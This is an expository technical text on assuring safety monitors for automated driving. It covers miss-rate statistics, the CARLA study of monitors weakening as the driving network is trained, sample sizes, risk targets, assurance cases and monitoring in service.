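The driving function (A) and its checker (B) cannot fail together if B is perfect, meaning that it has no faults. If B does have a fault, the bound is calculated as if B fails whenever A does, which is the worst case. Whether B has a fault does not change from one demand to the next, so A's failure on a particular demand is no evidence about it. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B has a fault. If A fails in one hazardous situation in 1,000, and the probability that B has any fault is one in 100, the probability that both fail in a given hazardous situation is at most one in 100,000.

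The multiplication applies to the true values of the two probabilities, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one discovery may undermine both beliefs, such as finding that both channels rest on the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby let the assessor set aside a probability for such shared doubts and add it to the product. If that probability is one in 10,000, it contributes ten times as much as the product in the example. When B is a monitor that triggers a response, its needless responses can also do harm, so they need a separate bound.

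It is hard to argue that a learned monitor is possibly perfect. Its engineers choose a threshold that accepts some errors, and a single missed failure in testing proves that it is imperfect. *p*<sub>B</sub> is then 1, and the bound is no better than it would be without a monitor. Retraining may remove that miss, but inspecting the new network cannot show that it has no others. The possible-perfection argument therefore suits a verified checker, but a learned monitor's reliability has to be shown by measuring its miss rate.

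### Whether training the driving function weakens its monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's miss rate can be measured once and reused as the driving function improves. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout. It was a conventional program that used lidar to measure the distance and relative speed of obstacles and applied the brakes.

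The researchers ran each of the five versions through 2,400 scenarios, using four random seeds for every combination of 150 starting points and four traffic levels. They first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the same actions with the monitor running, and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This paired design shows which crashes the monitor would have prevented, but it also means that the monitor could never cause a crash in these tests, for example by braking needlessly in front of another car.

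The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
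| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Training made the network safer at every level of traffic, but the car with the monitor crashed 4 to 18 per cent more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Combining the fifth version's failure rate with the miss rate measured on the second version would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent.

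Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. The network crashed every few kilometres and came from a single training run, and the 4 per cent difference in basic traffic could easily be chance. The monitored car also became safer at every level between the first version and the fifth. Still, the result means that a safety argument cannot treat the miss rate as a fixed property of the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change to the learned component.

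A learned nominal model may be especially prone to this effect, because developers often use its alarms to choose new training data. Suppose the invented car's driving function fails 10<sup>−4</sup> times an hour. Nine tenths of the failures occur in unfamiliar scenes, where the monitor catches them all, and the rest occur in familiar scenes, where it misses them all. Developers then retrain the driving function on the flagged scenes and remove 80 per cent of the unfamiliar failures. The total falls to 2.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour, but the monitor's miss rate rises from 10 to 36 per cent. The car is no less safe, since 10<sup>−5</sup> failures an hour still go undetected. But multiplying the new total by the old miss rate gives 2.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is too low by a factor of 3.6. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on a monitor's alerts makes the loss worse.

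### How many trials a miss rate needs

If a monitor catches all of *n* independent failures, its miss rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, by the same calculation as for test kilometres under ISO 21448. To support a miss rate of at most 1 per cent, the monitor must therefore catch every one of about 300 failures, and for 0.1 per cent, every one of about 3,000. If it misses one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and supporting the 1 per cent rate requires about 470 failures.

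Measuring the two factors separately seems to save a great deal of testing. To show directly that fewer than 10<sup>−5</sup> dangerous failures an hour get through, a car would have to drive 300,000 hours without one. To show that the driving function fails less than 10<sup>−4</sup> times an hour takes 30,000 hours without a failure, and a miss rate of 10 per cent takes only 30 trials. (If each bound has 95 per cent confidence, their product is sure of only 90 per cent.)

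But each of those 30 trials has to be a failure of the driving function. At 10<sup>−4</sup> failures an hour, a fleet takes 300,000 hours to produce 30, which is as long as the direct test, so road testing saves no time. Engineers save time only if they can produce realistic failures faster than ordinary driving does.

Showing a miss rate of 1 per cent requires 300 failures, or 3 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would accumulate those hours in 300 days, but would need more than eight years to show a rate of 0.1 per cent. By then the manufacturer will probably have retrained the driving function, and the old failures will no longer represent the new ones.

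The trials must also be independent. Suppose 300 test images come from ten drives of 30 images each, and the results within a drive have a correlation of 0.5. The images then count as only about 19 independent trials, since 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19. Even with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### What simulation and test tracks add

Engineers can deliberately cause failures in a simulator or on a test track. They can place a lorry across the road 300 times, or replay one failure with and without the monitor, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Werling and colleagues recommend recording all the sensor data and the true positions of the objects in track experiments. Engineers can then run each new software version on the same recordings without repeating the experiment. This works for perception, but a monitor that reacts to the car's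 own movements has to be tested in a simulation where the new software actually drives, because that software would have steered differently from the car in the recording.

The choice of experiments matters as much as their number. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that cuts in. In one test plan, 100 experiments change a single factor at a time. The results show that the vehicle's sideways position and the test car's speed matter, but not the vehicle's cut-in angle. A second plan tries all 16 combinations of high and low values for four factors, six times each. The results of these 96 experiments show that the angle matters too. It has a large effect at high speed but none at low speed, and the first plan varied it only at low speed. Low sun and wet tar may likewise be a problem for the invented car only when they occur together.

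A monitor's miss rate on real roads depends on how often each kind of failure occurs there, which a simulator can't measure. Suppose a simulated test contains equal numbers of two kinds of failure, and the monitor misses 40 per cent of those from misread tar seams and 2 per cent of those from unrecognised objects, or 21 per cent overall. If tar seams cause nine tenths of failures on the road, the true miss rate is about 36 per cent, and if they cause only one tenth, it is about 6 per cent. More simulated trials would make the estimate for each kind more precise, but the overall rate could still be anywhere between 6 and 36 per cent.

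### Where the target comes from

Whether a miss rate of 1 per cent is good enough depends on how much harm is acceptable. A common answer uses human drivers as the baseline. BMW's framework, which Werling and colleagues describe, requires a positive risk balance, meaning that switching the system on reduces risk on average. For each level of injury, the condition is

*k* × *λ*<sub>system</sub> < *λ*<sub>human</sub>,

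where the *λ*s are injuries per hour and *k* is a safety factor greater than 1.

In their example, which uses made-up statistics, human drivers cause 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> an hour. With *k* = 2, the system may cause half that rate, 7.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Suppose the driving function fails 10<sup>−4</sup> times an hour, and one failure in 100 would severely injure someone without a monitor. That makes 10<sup>−6</sup> severe injuries an hour. If every caught failure ends harmlessly, the monitor may miss 7.5 per cent of failures. If the engineers reserve nine tenths of the permitted risk for other hazards, it may miss only 0.75 per cent. To show that it meets this limit, they need to test it on about 400 failures without a miss.

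Choosing a real baseline is harder than this suggests. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013 and calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. At an average of 50 km/h, the American rate corresponds to about 3.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> deaths an hour. But that rate is an average across motorways and country roads, sober and drunk drivers, and old and new cars. A system that drives only in traffic jams, where deaths are rare, could easily beat the average and still be less safe than the drivers it replaces. Werling and colleagues note that a narrower operational design domain (ODD) can therefore make the target stricter.

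They also leave out crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The human figure must exclude the same crashes, or the comparison favours the car. A manufacturer that compares its car with a competent and careful driver, the benchmark in the UN rules, would need a baseline below the human average.

### An assurance case for the invented monitor

The UN rules require a safety case for the whole driving system, and if a manufacturer relies on a monitor, part of that case must cover the monitor. The University of York's AMLAS method sets out how to build a safety case for a learned component. It starts from the safety requirements that engineers allocate to the component, then covers data, training, verification and deployment.

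Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 adds a requirement that anyone making a safety argument list its defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or accept them openly as remaining risk. They must also state side claims, which justify the step from one claim to the next. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) apply the method to end-to-end driving software in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Their top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, is too vague to test, so they substitute the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. The side claim justifying this substitution is that those requirements are complete and correct.

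The same step reveals the main weakness of a monitor based only on novelty. Engineers can test whether it detects unusual driving. To substitute this for detecting dangerous driving, they need the side claim that the two coincide, and most of the experiments with driving models contradict it. For the invented car, suppose therefore that the monitor combines the nominal model with a detector trained on dangerous outcomes. Its case could consist of seven claims:

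| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The monitor has a requirement for every hazardous event that the safety analysis assigns to it |
| Data | The training and test data represent the conditions in the ODD |
| Error rates | It misses at most 0.75% of the driving function's hazardous failures, and its false alarms stay within their own limit |
| Timing | Each alarm leaves enough time to respond |
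| Independence | The miss rate also holds in the conditions that make the driving function fail |
| Fallback | The response to an alarm reduces the harm enough |
| Surveillance | The manufacturer would notice if any of these claims stopped being true |

Chen and colleagues try to make such lists complete by asking about people, tools, inputs, methods, measurements and the organisation at every stage of development. This helps find a missing document or an unqualified test tool, but it does not determine how low the miss rate has to be.

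### Hazards and data

The evidence for the first claim is a table that links each hazardous event, such as a drift towards a cyclist, to a condition that the monitor checks. The claim is weakest for events that nobody has listed. Salvi and colleagues present a safety case for their fuzzy-rule monitor that breaks the risk of hitting a stopped car down into smaller claims. One of these is that the analysis covers all the relevant perception errors, which they assume to be true. That assumption is defensible for one narrow scenario, but not for driving throughout a town.

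Engineers can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the probability that the next hazardous event will be of a new kind. This is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events recorded. If 200 recorded events include six kinds that occurred once each, the estimated probability is about 3 per cent. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it does not apply to a new city.

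AMLAS bases the data claim on whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It also separates development data from the data for final verification. A learned nominal model is unusual in that its training data should contain only good driving, while its test data should contain failures of the driving function.

The failures are the weaker part of the data. If engineers create them by degrading good images, as Vardal and colleagues do, the range of degradation has to match the conditions where the monitor will be used. If some fog is always present there, for instance, the mildest test images should contain that much. One picture can also yield many degraded copies. If some copies are used for training and others for testing, the monitor is tested on pictures it was trained on at a different level of degradation, and its score is too high.

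In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS in full to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians. SMIRK's detector is a neural network, and an autoencoder rejects detections that don't resemble the training data. The team published the software and the complete safety case, so other researchers can check each step. The case shows that engineers can carry out the whole method, but it doesn't show that the result would hold on a real road, because the training images and tests all come from a simulator and the ODD is very simple.

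### Error rates in different situations

The trials described above supply the evidence for the miss rate, but a single figure can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each. After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success is

*E* = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

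With no data, the estimate is 0.5. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as observations arrive. If it is unclear which situation the car is in, the method divides each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is a 0.8 probability that it was raining when a failure happened, the method adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

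Herd and colleagues tested this on an object detector, using real street pictures, but have not yet applied it to a monitor. The table shows their results for detecting people.

| Situation | People in the pictures | Estimated share detected | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 24,650 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
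| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the seemingly precise pooled figure obscures. With so few observations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44. An engineer could exclude such fog from the ODD or collect more data in those conditions.

The method would need one change to apply to a monitor. CUBICS weights each situation by how often it occurs, but the miss rate given a failure depends on how often the driving function fails in each situation. Suppose the monitor misses 5 per cent of failures in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and fog accounts for 1 per cent of driving but 30 per cent of failures. The miss rate is 5.5 per cent when weighted by driving and 18.5 per cent when weighted by failures.

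The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, and 300 failures in each would be more than 300,000 trials. Most situations will have very few trials, so their estimates will depend heavily on the starting value of 0.5. Labelling errors also distort the estimates most in these situations. If ten people from clear daytime pictures were mislabelled as fog, and the detector had found them at its usual daytime rate, the estimate for fog would rise from 0.25 to about 0.37.

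False alarms are much easier to count than misses, since every hour of ordinary driving is a trial, but the limit on them is hard to meet. If a needless stop in the lane causes a serious injury one time in 500, as in the invented figures for fallbacks, one such stop per 1,000 hours causes 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> injuries an hour. That is about 27 times the system's total limit of 7.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Even if the car caused no other injuries, it could make only one needless stop in about 27,000 hours. Engineers therefore have to reserve such stops for alarms that are very likely to be right. They must also show both error rates at the same threshold, because a monitor could pass the false-alarm test at a strict threshold and the miss test at a loose one without being able to pass both at any single threshold.

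### Timing, independence and fallback

An assurance case should count an alarm that comes too late to prevent a crash as a miss, as Terrosi and colleagues do. Otherwise a monitor could have a perfect detection rate even if it detected every collision only a tenth of a second before impact. The evidence that alarms come in time consists of measured delays for the whole chain from sensor to brakes.

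This claim is weakest when one cause degrades several parts of the chain. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and reduces tyre grip. Suppose the invented car detects an obstacle at 45 m in dry weather and 30 m in rain, and needs 23 m to stop on a dry road and 39 m on a wet one. Either effect alone leaves enough room to stop, but together they cause a collision. If it rains 10 per cent of the time, engineers who treat the two effects as independent expect them to coincide in 1 per cent of encounters, but they coincide in 10 per cent.

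Separate sensors support the independence claim but do not establish it. In the CARLA study, the monitor used lidar that the driving network did not have, yet the share of crashes it prevented still depended on how well the network drove. The best evidence comes from comparing the monitor's miss rate on the driving function's failures with its miss rate on all hazardous situations. If the two differ widely, as in the example with 60 and 10 per cent, the monitor and the driving function share a weakness that engineers should look for. The comparison needs many failures from the current version of the driving function, so a manufacturer that releases new software every month would have to collect a new set each time, or 4,800 failures a year at 400 per release.

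The fallback claim can fail even if the monitor is perfect. Let *q* be the share of harm that remains when the car responds to a correct alarm, and let *m* be the miss rate. The total share of the original harm that remains is *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*. The target calculation used *q* = 0. If a stop in the lane leaves a quarter of the harm in place, a monitor that never misses still leaves 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> severe injuries an hour, more than three times the permitted figure. The engineers would need a better fallback or a driving function that fails less than a third as often.

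### Surveillance in service

The last claim has to cover changes after release, including drift of the monitor's baseline. It depends on safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) derives such indicators from two directions. Safety engineers work down from the claims, and the specialists who built each function work up from the ways it can fail.

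Schubert and colleagues, who developed their process for four research vehicles, use a pedestrian crossing as an example. The safety engineers want to track the probability that the car fails to detect someone, but a moving car cannot measure this because it has no record of the people it missed. The specialists therefore offer substitutes, such as disagreement between several networks, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. Schubert and colleagues do not report how closely such substitutes follow the real miss rate.

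A manufacturer can check the miss rate afterwards using events found by other means, such as crashes, emergency braking or complaints. Suppose the fleet records 20 confirmed failures of the driving function and the monitor missed two. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, two or more misses in 20 would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, so the manufacturer should reopen the claim. It does not have to wait for 300 failures, because disproving a low miss rate can take far fewer trials than supporting one.

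This check works only if failures are found whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. If the manufacturer saves recordings only when there is an alarm, it will find almost no misses, however many there are. Engineers therefore also need to review a random sample of driving without alarms, but at one failure in 10,000 hours they would rarely find anything. The CUBICS estimate also responds slowly to deterioration, because it gives old and new observations equal weight. After 1,000 observations with a success rate of 95 per cent, 100 new ones at 60 per cent lower the estimate only to about 92 per cent. Herd and colleagues propose giving older evidence less weight in future versions. The manufacturer would then notice deterioration sooner, but each estimate would be based on fewer observations.
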